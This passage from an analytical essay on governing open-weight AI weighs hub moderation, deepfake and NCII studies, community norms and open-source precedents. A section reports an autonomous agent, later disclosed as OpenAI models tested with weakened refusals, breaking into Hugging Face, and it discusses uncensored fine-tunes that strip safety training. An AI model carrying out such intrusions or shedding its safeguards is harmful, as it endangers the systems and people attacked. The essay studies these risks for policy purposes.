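Too much deference also has drawbacks. Bostrom and colleagues concede that many advances came from people who defied their contemporaries, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* bases its objection on that point. For example, Casper and colleagues credit the open release of DeepSeek R1 with enabling independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. If every developer had been required to wait for the most cautious one, a single developer's objection would have blocked that research.

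### Threshold harm and cumulative harm

The argument that a single defector can defeat community control applies best to threshold harm, which one release can make possible no matter how many other developers hold back. The usual example is a model that could help an amateur make a pandemic virus. Cumulative harm instead grows with the number of people who have easy access to models that enable it. Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) is mostly a cumulative harm, because each additional person who makes it can create new victims.

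Suppose that 100 people each use an adapter to make 10 abusive images a month, 1,000 in all. If a hub deletes the adapter and 80 of them give up, the monthly total falls to 200. The file still exists, but the norm has prevented most of the harm. The benefit is smaller if the most active users persist. If the 80 who give up made only 5 images each and the other 20 made 30 each, the total falls from 1,000 to 600. Displacement, in which people turn to another host, would reduce the benefit further. A norm that prevents only some of the images can still be worthwhile, because each one prevented is a gain.

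An 80 percent cut in access is much less reassuring against an engineered pandemic, because one determined group could be enough to cause one. A norm can still provide delay. With five developers, cutting q from 5 to 1 percent lengthens the average wait from about four years to twenty, as long as no more developers acquire the ability. With 100 developers, the same reduction adds only about seven months.

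Whether delay helps depends on how quickly defenders can use it. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. Software companies could use those months to fix flaws. Defenders may need longer in biology. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries that capable models could let people turn viruses into weapons quickly, while defences would take years even in the best case.

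The two kinds of harm are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. Alexander expects damage from hacking to mount gradually, which would give governments time to react. He finds bioterrorism more frightening but notes that, of the attacks by non-state groups that Wikipedia lists, the median one killed nobody. He thinks AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so a small attack should come first as a warning. But he acknowledges that attacks are so rare, and AI improves so fast, that no one may attempt one between those two points. A community that relied on such a warning would be taking a serious risk, because it could not withdraw the models already in circulation.

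### What the sceptics propose instead

Few prominent sceptics want to ban open-weight models altogether. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), value the benefits of open release but call it irresponsible to publish a model capable of creating weapons of mass destruction. They want thorough testing and independent evaluation before anyone releases a model that might have that ability. Özcan and colleagues would make openness depend on demonstrated safety, with enforceable standards for each level of access.

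Amodei also rejects a ban and calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wants mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and exemptions for less capable ones. He heads a company that sells access to closed models, so he has a commercial interest in the outcome, although his proposal would cover its models too.

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, goes further and would prohibit models that fail a mandatory review. He answers the objection that criminals would get them anyway by pointing out that governments still ban guns and child abuse material. A ban would push dangerous models underground, and ordinary companies and users would be less likely to use them. This is a good argument that a ban would reduce cumulative harm, but a ban would offer less protection against a determined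 attacker who already has the file.

A version of the unilateralist's curse also applies to governments. Bostrom and colleagues warn that if everyone defers to national law, the most permissive country may decide for the world. Most of the capable open-weight models that Hedlin surveys are Chinese, so American rules alone would not cover many of the important developers. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global and would need China's agreement, and MacCarthy also calls for cooperation between the United States and China. Hedlin wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority, so that users have an alternative to Chinese ones.

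Governments cannot recall downloaded weights either. Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes how an American export order in June 2026 led Anthropic to disable two closed models for all its customers worldwide. Such an order could not disable copies of a model on private disks, and Khawam argues that export controls can work only at the right chokepoints. MacCarthy would also rely on chokepoints, namely hubs such as Hugging Face and the cloud companies that rent out computers to run large models.

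## The case for relying on a few hubs and developers

MacCarthy's plan to regulate hubs and cloud companies assumes that most open-weight models reach their users through a small number of organisations. People who would rather do without a regulator can make the same assumption. If it is right, a safety norm has to bind only the companies that train the popular base models and the sites where people look for them, rather than all 18 million users of Hugging Face. Someone could still make a harmful adapter at home and pass it to friends, but few strangers would find it.

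Norms for developers and norms for hubs can reinforce each other. Suppose that a developer's filtering of its training data puts off a fraction a of the people who would misuse a model, and a hub's refusal to host harmful adapters puts off a fraction b of those who remain. The share who carry on is

(1 − a) × (1 − b).

If a and b are both 0.6, 16 percent of people carry on. The true share would probably be higher, because people who persist despite the filtering are likely to be more determined than average. Filtering also does little against threshold harm.

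### How concentrated the ecosystem is

Hugging Face analysed activity on its own site between January and August 2026. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), the company found 2.96 million public model repositories, and 1.5 percent of them accounted for 99.2 percent of all downloads. The analyst firm theCUBE Research concludes that the supply of open AI looks fragmented but its use is concentrated.

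However, 1.5 percent of 2.96 million repositories is about 44,000, which is more than "a few". The 200 models that account for half of downloads are a more manageable group. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of how widely people use open models, identifies about 1,500 mainline models as the foundation of the ecosystem, and a team could examine that many. The exact percentages are uncertain. The August analysis put 85.6 percent of models below 200 lifetime downloads, while Hugging Face had put the share at about half in March, so the two analyses may have counted differently.

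Downloads are also a poor guide to danger. One small model, which helps software compare the meaning of sentences, had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months. Thirteen of the 25 most downloaded models date from 2022, and none from 2026. Models with more than 100 billion parameters, which include the most capable ones, make up 1 percent of all-time downloads. Hugging Face says automated systems inflate the counts for small models. A hub that checked only its most downloaded files would mostly check harmless ones, and could miss an adapter that 50 people had used to make non-consensual intimate imagery.

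The concentration of base models is better evidence for relying on a few developers. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's count of 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, 2.6 times the number for all of Meta's models. Google's models had 82,506. People were adding about 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day. Anything Alibaba filters out of its training data is therefore missing from the starting point of many later models.

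Alibaba has much less influence over its models after release. The Qwen team published only 54 of the 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, a compressed file format that many people use to run models at home. The third-largest source of derivatives is Unsloth, a community account that compresses other developers' models and prepares them for fine-tuning. Hugging Face estimates that independent developers' share of downloads more than doubled, based on data from *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), which covers weekly downloads of 851,000 models from June 2020 to August 2025. Hugging Face says these intermediaries now steer a meaningful part of what typical users can run. A norm among large companies would not bind them, but a hub's rules would, as long as they publish there.

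The leading developers also change quickly. Baidu released nothing on Hugging Face in 2024 but more than 100 models in 2025. Meta's Llama models stopped dominating the list of most-liked models within a year. An agreement among today's leaders would need new members almost every year.

### Tracing deepfake videos to a few models

In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) looked at whether this harm is concentrated in a few families of open-weight models. They started with general-purpose video generators on Hugging Face that dated from 2024 or later and had more than 10,000 downloads in the previous month, which gave them ten families. They then counted search results for each family on six Reddit forums, three of them for sexual content, on Civitai, and on a site that archives Civitai's models. The table gives the results for the family most common on Civitai.

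| Where they searched | Share of non-sexual results | Share of sexual results |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit forums | 16% | 40% |
| Models on Civitai and the archive | 41% | 62% |
| Videos on Civitai | 91% | 94% |

A second family accounted for another 46 percent of the sexual results on Reddit, bringing the combined share to 86 percent. The Civitai videos are weaker evidence that people favour a particular model for sexual content, because the leading family was almost as dominant in everything else. But that dominance is enough for a norm that binds only a few developers, because one company's choices before release could have affected most of these videos.

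Because searching for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) raises legal and ethical problems, Kamachee and colleagues measured sexual content in general and assumed that the models people often use for it are also often used for NCII. This assumption is plausible for realistic video, but search results cannot be used to count victims.

One study compared two versions of an older image generator to see whether a developer's choices matter. The developer trained the earlier version on loosely filtered web data and filtered sexual content out of the data for the later one. Civitai had 37,075 sexual derivatives of the earlier version and 186 of the later one, a 199-fold difference. Most of that gap exists because the later version was unpopular for every purpose. For every 100 non-sexual derivatives, the earlier version had 49 sexual ones and the later version had 20, which suggests a real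 but much smaller effect.

The filtering was one reason the later version was unpopular, since Reddit users complained that it could not produce sexual content. They could keep using the earlier version, which its developer could not recall. A careful developer may therefore make its own model safer and still lose some users to a less safe one.

Only four of the ten video developers mentioned filtering the training data in their technical reports, each in less than a paragraph, and one discussed safeguards added after the main training. None reported testing how their models behaved after harmful fine-tuning. Kamachee and colleagues wrote to all ten and received one brief reply. Some developers may have done more than they disclosed, but outsiders cannot enforce a norm without knowing who is following it.

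The study recommends that developers filter their data more thoroughly, train models to resist relearning sexual content, and test them after harmful fine-tuning. Developers with enough resources could also release a model in stages, offering access through their own servers before they publish the weights. Hubs should look for models designed to produce non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) and remove them without waiting for complaints.

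Kamachee and colleagues reject the argument that such steps are pointless once one harmful model is available. They cite research on piracy in which removing links from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14 percent, even though determined people could still find pirated copies. Many people who make NCII are teenagers, who may give up more easily. The comparison is imperfect because someone who can't find a pirated film can buy a legal copy, while NCII has no lawful substitute.

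Control over a model also does not prevent misuse if the owner chooses not to exercise that control. One company kept its generator closed but deliberately allowed people to make sexual videos with it. At the peak of a later wave of misuse, people used the company's image-editing feature to make 7,751 sexualised images an hour.

### What a hub can do

In *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, Gorwa and Veale (2024) examine Hugging Face, Civitai and the code-sharing site GitHub as intermediaries. A hub connects developers with users and makes models much easier to use, though it usually doesn't make the models or decide what people do with them. This position makes it a "chokepoint".

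Relying on a few hubs also gives them a difficult job. A moderator on a video site can watch a video, but a moderator on a hub has to run a model to see what it produces. Gorwa and Veale point out that a model can both contain objectionable content and serve as an open-ended tool. A hub may therefore have to judge an adapter by its name, description and sample pictures, or test it and guess what people will use it to make.

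Besides deleting a model, a hub can label it with a warning, or leave it out of search results and recommendations so that few people find it. It can also gate the model, requiring people to meet certain conditions before they download it, as Hugging Face does with FLUX.1 dev. In 2022 a developer trained a language model on posts from a forum notorious for racist abuse and published it on Hugging Face, which eventually disabled access. A hub that used its milder powers for minor breaches would have the graduated sanctions that Garrido-Merchán found missing from most AI commons. Gating also restores a little of the boundary that open release removes, because the hub has some record of who downloaded the model.

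Gating or deleting a model works best soon after its release. Hugging Face reports that interest in an open model peaks almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average. If adapters follow the same pattern, gating one on its first day affects most of its audience, while deleting it after nearly five months, as happened with some adapters of celebrities that Kamachee and colleagues mention, affects far fewer people.

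### Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026, Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn*, put the price at about 86 times Hugging Face's annualised revenue, compared with a valuation by investors of $4.5 billion in 2023. Nvidia is presumably paying for the site's position as well as its earnings.

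Huang promised that Hugging Face would stay open to models from every developer, and that users could still choose their own software, cloud company and chips without having to use Nvidia's hardware. He also said Nvidia could help improve the platform's safety and its evaluation of models. He did not say who would decide what the site may host, or whether users would have any part in those decisions.

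Stanciuc considers the site's neutrality a big reason people use it, and American competition officials have questioned whether that neutrality would last. In October, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) relayed that the Justice Department was asking whether Nvidia would "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and could use it to hurt rivals. The department and Nvidia declined to comment. The deal had not closed by 4 December, when EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported that it still needed regulators' clearance.

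The officials' concern is about competition, but it also supports the view that a hub is a chokepoint and points to a safety problem. Nvidia and its competitor AMD each published more than 200 open models in 2026, more than any other company. If a Hugging Face owned by Nvidia gated one of AMD's models as unsafe, AMD could reasonably suspect a commercial motive, and if it also approved a similar Nvidia model, everyone else could suspect one too. An owner that feared such accusations might host almost everything. In Valencia's water court, a syndic involved in a dispute does not help judge it, but Huang announced no such arrangement for Hugging Face.

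### Whether a privately owned hub is community governance

Under Ostrom's third design principle, collective choice, most of the people affected by a rule can help change it. Hugging Face has gone some way towards this by putting a policy to "public discussion" in 2022, as Gorwa and Veale describe. But users who comment on a policy do not decide it, whereas the farmers of Valencia elected the officials who enforced their rules. The users who uploaded the models also have no vote on the sale, in which shareholders are to receive about $11.9 billion and up to $1 billion is set aside to retain employees.

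Developers can leave a hub, and they can copy a model to another site in a few hours, whereas a farmer could not move his land to another canal. But the audience does not move with the model, so a developer who leaves alone loses readers and downloads while Hugging Face loses very little. The threat of leaving becomes serious only if many popular developers go together. Until then, a hub's owner has stronger reasons to listen to its shareholders, or to the payment companies whose pressure led Civitai to change its rules.

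A hub without collective choice may still succeed, since Cox and colleagues found only a moderate link between this principle and success. They found much stronger evidence for monitors who answer to users, and Hugging Face looks weak here too. The company pays and supervises its own moderators, much as the local authorities paid and supervised the monitors in the Nepalese forest where people began to take too much timber.

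Whether a hub's rule counts as a community norm depends on whether its users support it. Suppose Hugging Face bans adapters for making non-consensual intimate imagery. If users also report and shun the people who break the ban, the company is helping a community enforce its own norm. If they comply only because the site deletes their uploads, the ban is private regulation, and a new owner could quickly end it. Private regulation can still prevent a great deal of harm without a state regulator, but it is not what Ostrom meant by self-government.

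Giving users more power could also make some people less safe. The members of an image-making site might vote to allow adapters that generate sexual images of real women, who would have no vote, while a company worried about its reputation might ban such adapters. Ostrom's principle that people affected by a rule should have a say in it would include these women, since the rule affects them most. A hub that took the principle seriously would let people like them help write its rules and give them a quick way to have a model removed, even when most of its users wanted to keep it.

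## Do the communities agree on what is out of bounds?

A hub can delete an adapter even if its users disagree with the rule, but it needs their agreement if they are to report other adapters that break it or refuse to build on them. The hubs' written rules show what operators are willing to restrict, and user discussions give some idea of how much of this users accept.

### What seven hubs restrict

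Wang, Xu and Lin (*Monet*, 2026) compared the policies of seven hubs for text-to-image models. Two experts independently sorted the hubs' rules into categories and largely agreed (0.90 on a scale that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement). The table shows how many hubs ban or restrict each kind of content.

| Kind of content | Hubs that restrict it | Hubs with no such rule found |
|---|---|---|
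| Likenesses of real people, including deepfakes | 7 | None |
| Hate, harassment and extremism | 7 | None |
| Infringement of intellectual property | 7 | None |
| Intimidating criminal conduct | 6 | ModelScope |
| Minors in sexual contexts | 5 | Shakker, TensorArt |
| Illegal drugs and regulated goods | 5 | Civitai, ModelScope |
| Political misinformation | 5 | Civitai, Hugging Face |
| Coercive or illegal sexual acts | 4 | Hugging Face, Shakker, TensorArt |
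| Explicit sexual content | 4 | Hugging Face, Shakker, TensorArt |
| Death and injury; cruel violence | 4 | ModelScope, Shakker, TensorArt |
| Spam and deception | 4 | Civitai, Hugging Face, ModelScope |
| Sexualised poses; realistic sexual content | 3 | Civitai, Hugging Face, Shakker, TensorArt |
| Self-harm and dangerous behaviour | 3 | Hugging Face, ModelScope, Shakker, TensorArt |
| Horror | 1 | All except LiblibAI |
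| Health and medical information | 1 | All except SeaArt |

Wang and colleagues count 17 kinds of content, two pairs of which share a row here. Only three of the 17 are restricted by all seven hubs. LiblibAI and SeaArt restrict 16 each, while Shakker and TensorArt restrict seven each. Wang and colleagues call a service harmful if any hub restricts it, so a horror picture counts as harmful because one hub restricts it. This definition is sensible for finding models, but it makes the hubs appear to agree more than they do.

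Some of the differences probably come from national law. Pornography is legal in some countries and banned in others, and two of the three hubs that restrict even sexualised poses, LiblibAI and ModelScope, are Chinese.

Only five of the seven hubs have a rule on sexual content involving minors, though the other two may prohibit it under a general ban on illegal material. Hubs can also set rules outside their terms of service. The table shows no rule on explicit sexual content for TensorArt, yet 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reported that the site had "temporarily" restricted pornographic models and models of celebrities. The rules for one TensorArt competition, quoted in an earlier 404 Media article, also barred child pornography.

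A written rule also doesn't prove that users accept the norm. TensorArt restricted those models because payment companies pressured it. All seven hubs have a rule on intellectual property, but Wang and colleagues found 23,947 models advertised for restricted purposes, more than a third of which involved infringing intellectual property. Hugging Face forbids sexual content "created without explicit consent", but Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models on the site designed to make pornographic images of female celebrities.

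Agreement between different kinds of organisation is somewhat better evidence. GitHub, which mainly hosts code, bars AI projects designed to create sexual material involving minors or sexually explicit media of people without their consent. The licence for FLUX.1 dev has similar prohibitions. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* justifies its rules on the grounds that people should have a say in what they see and in how others represent them. Still, sharing non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) is illegal in the United States and Britain, so some of this agreement may reflect fear of the law.

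### What members of r/LocalLLaMA want

*Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) examines r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit forum for people who run open-weight models on their own computers. The researchers collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from March 2023 to January 2025. Software grouped the posts into 56 topics. The researchers chose 23 relevant to their questions and sampled the most discussed threads. One researcher coded these threads for themes and discussed the themes with the rest of the team. The paper gives two sample sizes, 134 posts with 2,270 comments and 124 posts with 14,813 comments, so its theme counts are best treated as rough.

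Members disagreed about what makes a model open. Some purists wanted the training data and code as well as the weights, so that others could rebuild the model. Other purists replied that software licences had never required this, and that open code for running the model was enough. Pragmatists cared more about what they could do with a release. They considered the weights the valuable part, since hardly anyone can afford to retrain a large model. One member urged the others to be more grateful for what Meta had given away.

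On the pragmatic view, a model is open to the extent that people can do what they want with it, so every refusal makes it less open. Members complained about "paternalistic" filters, and one compared a restricted model to "a dull knife that can't cut". Many liked "uncensored" fine-tunes, whose makers have tried to remove such refusals, and used them for purposes ranging from horror stories to erotic role-play. Of 42 coded passages about role-play, only two contained objections based on its risks. Lee and colleagues found users who wanted safety training removed, which researchers often describe as a danger of open weights.

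Members were also suspicious of regulation. They saw talk of safety as a way for large companies to shut out competitors. They objected to SB 1047, a California bill, because its "kill switch" requirement could not work for models that anyone can download. Some welcomed open releases because these would make later laws pointless.

Members thought the risk of misuse was low, and argued that bad actors would exist whether or not open models were available. This argument is weakest for cumulative harm. Members also warned that banning models from trusted sites would drive people to less secure sources, such as "a random torrent". That is a fair objection to a ban, but hubs also have some influence because people who value a trusted source lose something if it excludes them.

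The forum has its own norms. When someone posted impressive test results, experienced members pointed out tests that might have been cherry-picked, and the posters usually responded by running new ones or improving the model. Members praised people who shared useful tools, and two developers published their code after others encouraged them. Threads in the sample also warned about malicious model files, which can harm whoever downloads them. These norms mostly protect the members. Lee and colleagues describe no similar pressure on anyone to hold back a model that might harm outsiders.

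This does not show that members would tolerate anything. To respect privacy, the researchers left out deleted or removed posts, but removed posts would show the forum's limits most clearly. They also did not ask about sexual images of children or of real people, which even someone who wants a model to write gruesome fiction may find repellent. The most discussed threads may attract people with strong opinions. The discussions they studied ended in January 2025, when open-weight models were much less capable of hacking than they are now.

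### The Hugging Face security incident

In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) recounts how staff tried to use leading commercial models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. The models' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack material. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on Hugging Face's own machines, so no sensitive data left the company. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

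Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, reported that Hugging Face could detect the intrusion only with the Chinese model GLM-5.2. But Hugging Face says its existing AI-based monitoring system flagged the intrusion, and GLM-5.2 helped with the later analysis.

Many people took the incident as a reason to oppose restrictions, because the safeguards had hindered the victim but not the intruder. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's chief adviser on AI, said that "the guardrails actually impaired defensive security" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). He saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones would do anyway. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said open models let his team work "without asking anyone's permission". Nvidia and dozens of other companies then formed an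 alliance to build open-source AI tools for cyber defence.

Security researchers had already made similar complaints. In June, after the American government acted against two Anthropic models, Moussouris argued that any fix would make the models less useful to defenders (Axios, *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). An analyst trying to understand malicious code and a criminal trying to improve it may send a model the same request. If their requests are identical, a filter will block the same share of both, however strict it is.

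But the incident is weaker evidence against safeguards than Sacks suggested. Hugging Face wrote that it was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Delangue has a commercial interest in open models and had opposed restrictions on them before. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the intruder was a group of its own models, which it was testing with their usual refusals reduced. The incident therefore also showed what capable models can do when their safeguards are weak. Perrigo notes that safety advocates saw it as a warning of what could happen when open-weight models become as capable.

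Sacks's argument is a version of the marginal-risk test and has the same weakness. If American developers removed a safeguard because Chinese developers lacked it, the Chinese developers would have even less reason to add one.

### Vetted access for defenders

A company that runs its own models can treat defenders and attackers differently if it knows who they are. OpenAI had begun to do this before the incident. In April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described how OpenAI was shifting from restricting what models can do to checking who uses their most sensitive abilities. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Approved defenders are refused less often when they analyse malware or look for software flaws, but OpenAI still blocks activities such as stealing credentials or attacking other people's systems.

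Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* went from one access level to three in October 2026. The "Defense Access" tier covers incident response and malware analysis, which are close to what Hugging Face needed. Companies, independent researchers and open-source maintainers can apply.

Vetting resolves much of the complaint about refusals, but defenders have to arrange it in advance. OpenAI's programme was running in April, but the company added Hugging Face only after the intrusion. Hugging Face's advice to have a suitable model tested and ready before an incident also requires planning ahead. Under vetting, the company that owns the model still decides who counts as a defender, so Delangue's objection about permission remains, and defenders may still have to send that company sensitive data.

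Developers of open-weight models cannot vet people in this way after release. If they weaken a dangerous ability beforehand, they weaken it for everyone, so Moonshot's decision to cut hacking data probably made its model less useful to defenders as well.

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, wants the community to build open-weight models specifically for defence and deploy them widely before the next attack. Hugging Face has also formed a team to work on the safety and alignment of open models, according to 鲍's *被OpenAI的AI攻破之后，Hugging Face创始人刊文*, a Chinese-language account of an article Wolf wrote for the *Financial Times* in September. Attackers could download a defensive model too, so Wolf's proposal makes sense only if defenders would gain more from the model than attackers would.

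### Shared and disputed norms

The norms against sexual images of children and of real people who have not consented seem to be the most widely shared. Hubs, GitHub and at least one major developer have written them down, and none of the arguments for openness described above depends on allowing such images. All seven hubs also restrict hate and extremism, although they may differ on what counts. All seven also ban infringing intellectual property, but so many people ignore the ban that it looks more like a site rule than a norm.

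People disagree much more about sexual and violent fiction involving adults, and about whether models should refuse security questions. The main difference seems to be how much a restriction hurts legitimate users. A novelist or security analyst loses nothing when an NCII adapter is removed, but may find a model useless if it refuses to discuss violence or malicious code. In the security dispute, both sides want fewer successful attacks but disagree about which policy would achieve that.

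This pattern is a problem for self-government. The communities agree most about NCII, where the harm builds up over many cases and even a partly effective norm helps. They agree less about hacking, where a single release of a very capable model could do serious damage. The image hubs' policies and the forum study offer little evidence on whether they agree about biological weapons.

People can also agree that an act is wrong without agreeing on how to prevent it. A member of r/LocalLLaMA might report an adapter made to generate fake nudes of a classmate and still object if a developer trained a model to refuse all sexual requests. A hub that removes such adapters can therefore expect more support from users than a developer who trains a model to refuse broadly.

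## Does the record of open-source software carry over?

Open-source software is the best-known case of strangers online making rules for one another and keeping them for decades. Its developers publish their source code, the human-readable instructions of a program, under licences that let anyone read, change and share it. Open-weight developers took much of their vocabulary, many of their licences and the layout of their hubs from open-source software. Whether they can also adopt its ways of keeping order depends on how those worked and what they were for.

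### How Debian came to govern itself

Debian is a free, Linux-based operating system that volunteers have run since 1993. In *The Emergence of Governance in an Open Source Community*, O'Mahony and Ferraro (2007) studied its first 13 years using 48 interviews, notes from 32 meetings and more than 17,000 mailing-list messages. At first the founder made decisions after listening to contributors. When he left in 1996, he handed the project to a trusted lieutenant without consulting the members. The new leader began calling himself "president" and launched several schemes to organise the growing group. Members objected and persuaded him to withdraw from the project's first election, which he had proposed.

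His successor promised to be less directive and led the drafting of a constitution, which 357 developers ratified. Members have elected a leader every year since 1999, but the post has little power. The leader must follow the developers' consensus and has no more say than anyone else over what goes into the software. Any member can propose a general resolution to overrule or remove the leader, and a separate technical committee settles disputes between developers. Members used general resolutions only five times in eight years. In 2006 some members tried to remove the leader by general resolution and lost the vote.

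Members said they wanted hands-off leaders, but candidates who promised to be hands-off never won an election. To find out what members did value, O'Mahony and Ferraro compared the 2003 leadership team with the other developers, 815 people in all. The leaders maintained about as many pieces of software as the others, but theirs had more users. The leaders had met an average of 43 other developers in person, compared with about nine for the average developer. These estimates are rough because the team made up about 1 percent of the sample. Some leaders may also have met more people because they were already prominent.

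Face-to-face meetings also had a security purpose. Every Debian developer could upload to the shared archive, and *Managing the Boundaries of an 'Open' Project* (Ferraro and O'Mahony, 2009) describes members' fear that a "Trojan" contributor would join to plant bugs or viruses. Debian responded by checking identities. Two people meet, one shows a passport or driving licence, and the other adds a digital signature vouching that a cryptographic key belongs to that person. Developers then sign their uploads so others can trace each one to a name. An organiser of these meetings warned anyone who vouched for an absent person: "I won't sign your key, and I'll suggest that others don't either".

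By 1999 newcomers were adding software faster than anyone was fixing its bugs. The project's leader stopped admitting new members for almost six months while a committee designed an admissions process. The committee proposed an identity check and a trial period in which applicants would show their skill and their agreement with the project's principles.

Debian thus acquired the clear boundary that open-weight communities struggle to draw. Anyone could still copy and alter the software, but only members could change the official version. A group that publishes models could likewise control its name and its own collection, though not the files once people had copies.

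### What separates lasting projects from abandoned ones

Few open-source projects resemble Debian. *Preliminary steps toward a general theory of Internet-based collective-action* (Schweik and English, 2013) summarises the five-year study behind Schweik and English's 2012 book. The study covered SourceForge, then the leading site for hosting open-source projects. They counted a project as successful if it had produced three meaningful releases and was useful to at least a few people, and they checked their method by reviewing 300 randomly chosen projects by hand.

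| State of the project in 2009 | Projects | Share (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoned before a first release | 67,126 | 39% |
| Abandoned after a first release | 53,450 | 31% |
| Successful | 24,899 | 14% |
| Active, but too early to classify | 28,858 | 17% |

Schweik and English also invited the administrators of 50,000 projects to answer a survey and received 1,403 usable replies. Before the first release, surviving projects mostly had leaders who worked hard and set clear goals. After it, the best predictors were downloads, bug reports, leadership and help from people outside the formal team. A statistical model using such factors correctly sorted 448 of 500 projects into successful and abandoned. Part of that accuracy comes from the definition of success, which excluded projects without users. The low response rate also means the sample may be unusual.

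SourceForge projects offer little support for Ostrom's principle of collective choice. Most of them, whether they lasted or not, had a "benevolent dictator", a single leader who makes the main decisions. Teams usually had one to three members. *Sustainability in Open Source Software Commons* (Schweik, 2013) advises project leaders to keep rules lean and informal, and to add formal ones if the team grows. The programmer Eric Raymond had argued that contributors drift away as a project imposes more requirements on them. A safety test or a compulsory model card would be another requirement, so a volunteer project would have some reason to avoid both.

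The Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit that supports hundreds of projects, places new projects in an incubator, where mentors teach them the foundation's rules. To graduate, a project must make at least two releases, comply with the Apache licence and draw its main developers from at least three organisations. The foundation retires projects that fail to graduate.

Yin, Chakraborti and colleagues (2022), in *Open Source Software Sustainability*, studied 253 of these projects, of which 204 had graduated and 49 had retired. They trained software to find sentences stating a rule or norm and ran it on 1.2 million emails. People in graduated projects wrote more of these sentences, and their communities kept growing over the first six months. But graduated projects also exchanged more email overall, so talk of rules may be a sign of a busy project rather than what kept it going. In testing,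 about a third of the sentences the software picked out were not statements of rules.

In *Do We Run How We Say We Run?*, Chakraborti, Atkisson and colleagues (2023) studied 208 Apache projects. They measured how closely each project's discussions matched the foundation's written policies, and whether its members spent their time on the subjects with the most rules. Neither measure had much connection with whether a project graduated from Apache's incubator. Projects followed the formal rules, but their day-to-day governance mostly dealt with other things. The paper also cites earlier research in which developers showed little interest in codes of conduct or saw them as a distraction from programming. A model hub that only added more rules could expect a similar response.

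Apache's practice of having releases approved twice looks worth copying. In 2011 the developers of HCatalog, an Apache project, prepared its first official version. They tried installing it, reported missing files, fixed the problems and voted to publish. They then needed approval from the leadership of Apache's incubator, because a bad release would reflect on the whole foundation. Developers collaborating on an open-weight model could likewise test it and vote on its release, then seek approval from a wider body that would share the damage if the release went wrong.

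All of these studies measure whether a project survived, but a project can thrive for decades without anyone in it considering the people outside it. Evidence about safety has to come from cases where someone tried to do damage.

### The Linux kernel's ban on a university

In August 2020 researchers at the University of Minnesota sent the developers of the Linux kernel a handful of patches, or proposed changes, under false names. The patches contained deliberate flaws, to test whether reviewers would notice. The researchers later said they had made sure none of the flaws could enter the kernel. In April 2021 another member of the same research group sent patches that seemed worthless. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the kernel's most senior maintainers, stopped accepting contributions from anyone at the university and proposed removing its earlier work. Within days the university had suspended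 the research, and the researchers had apologised and withdrawn their paper.

Kernel developers then re-examined 435 changes that people at the university had made over the years. They judged 349 correct, and found 39 that still needed fixing and 25 that had already been fixed. The Technical Advisory Board, which kernel developers elect, reported that reviewers had caught or ignored every deliberately flawed patch. It asked the university to have an experienced developer check future patches before sending them.

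The monitoring was thorough in that a maintainer has to accept each change before it enters the kernel, and volunteers could use the public record to find everything the university had contributed. But at least 64 faulty changes had already passed review, apparently through honest mistakes, and a skilful saboteur might also have got faulty changes through.

The punishment was severe from the start, unlike the small fines of Castellón, and it fell on many people who had done nothing wrong. But it gave the university a strong reason to control its own staff, and the board's request gave the university a way to be readmitted. The punishment worked quickly because the researchers were identifiable, had an employer, and stood to lose a conference paper.

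### The XZ Utils backdoor

XZ Utils is a small file-compression program included in most Linux systems. For years one unpaid volunteer maintained it. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him helpful patches. Other accounts, probably fake, then complained about slow progress and pressed him to share control. Jia Tan eventually gained the right to publish new versions and in February 2024 released one with a hidden backdoor, which could have given whoever controlled it access to a huge number of servers.

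Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, exposed the backdoor in XZ Utils on 29 March 2024. He had noticed that logging in to a test machine took half a second longer than it should, and traced the cause. The compromised version had reached test editions of the Linux systems Debian and Fedora, but not the stable editions that most servers run.

Nobody caught the fault in XZ Utils for about five weeks. Once Freund became suspicious, open code helped because he could trace the fault himself and warn everyone in public. Very few people had been looking at XZ Utils, although millions depended on it. It therefore did not meet the condition in the programmers' maxim "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", which advocates of open models often repeat and Osborne and colleagues also quote.

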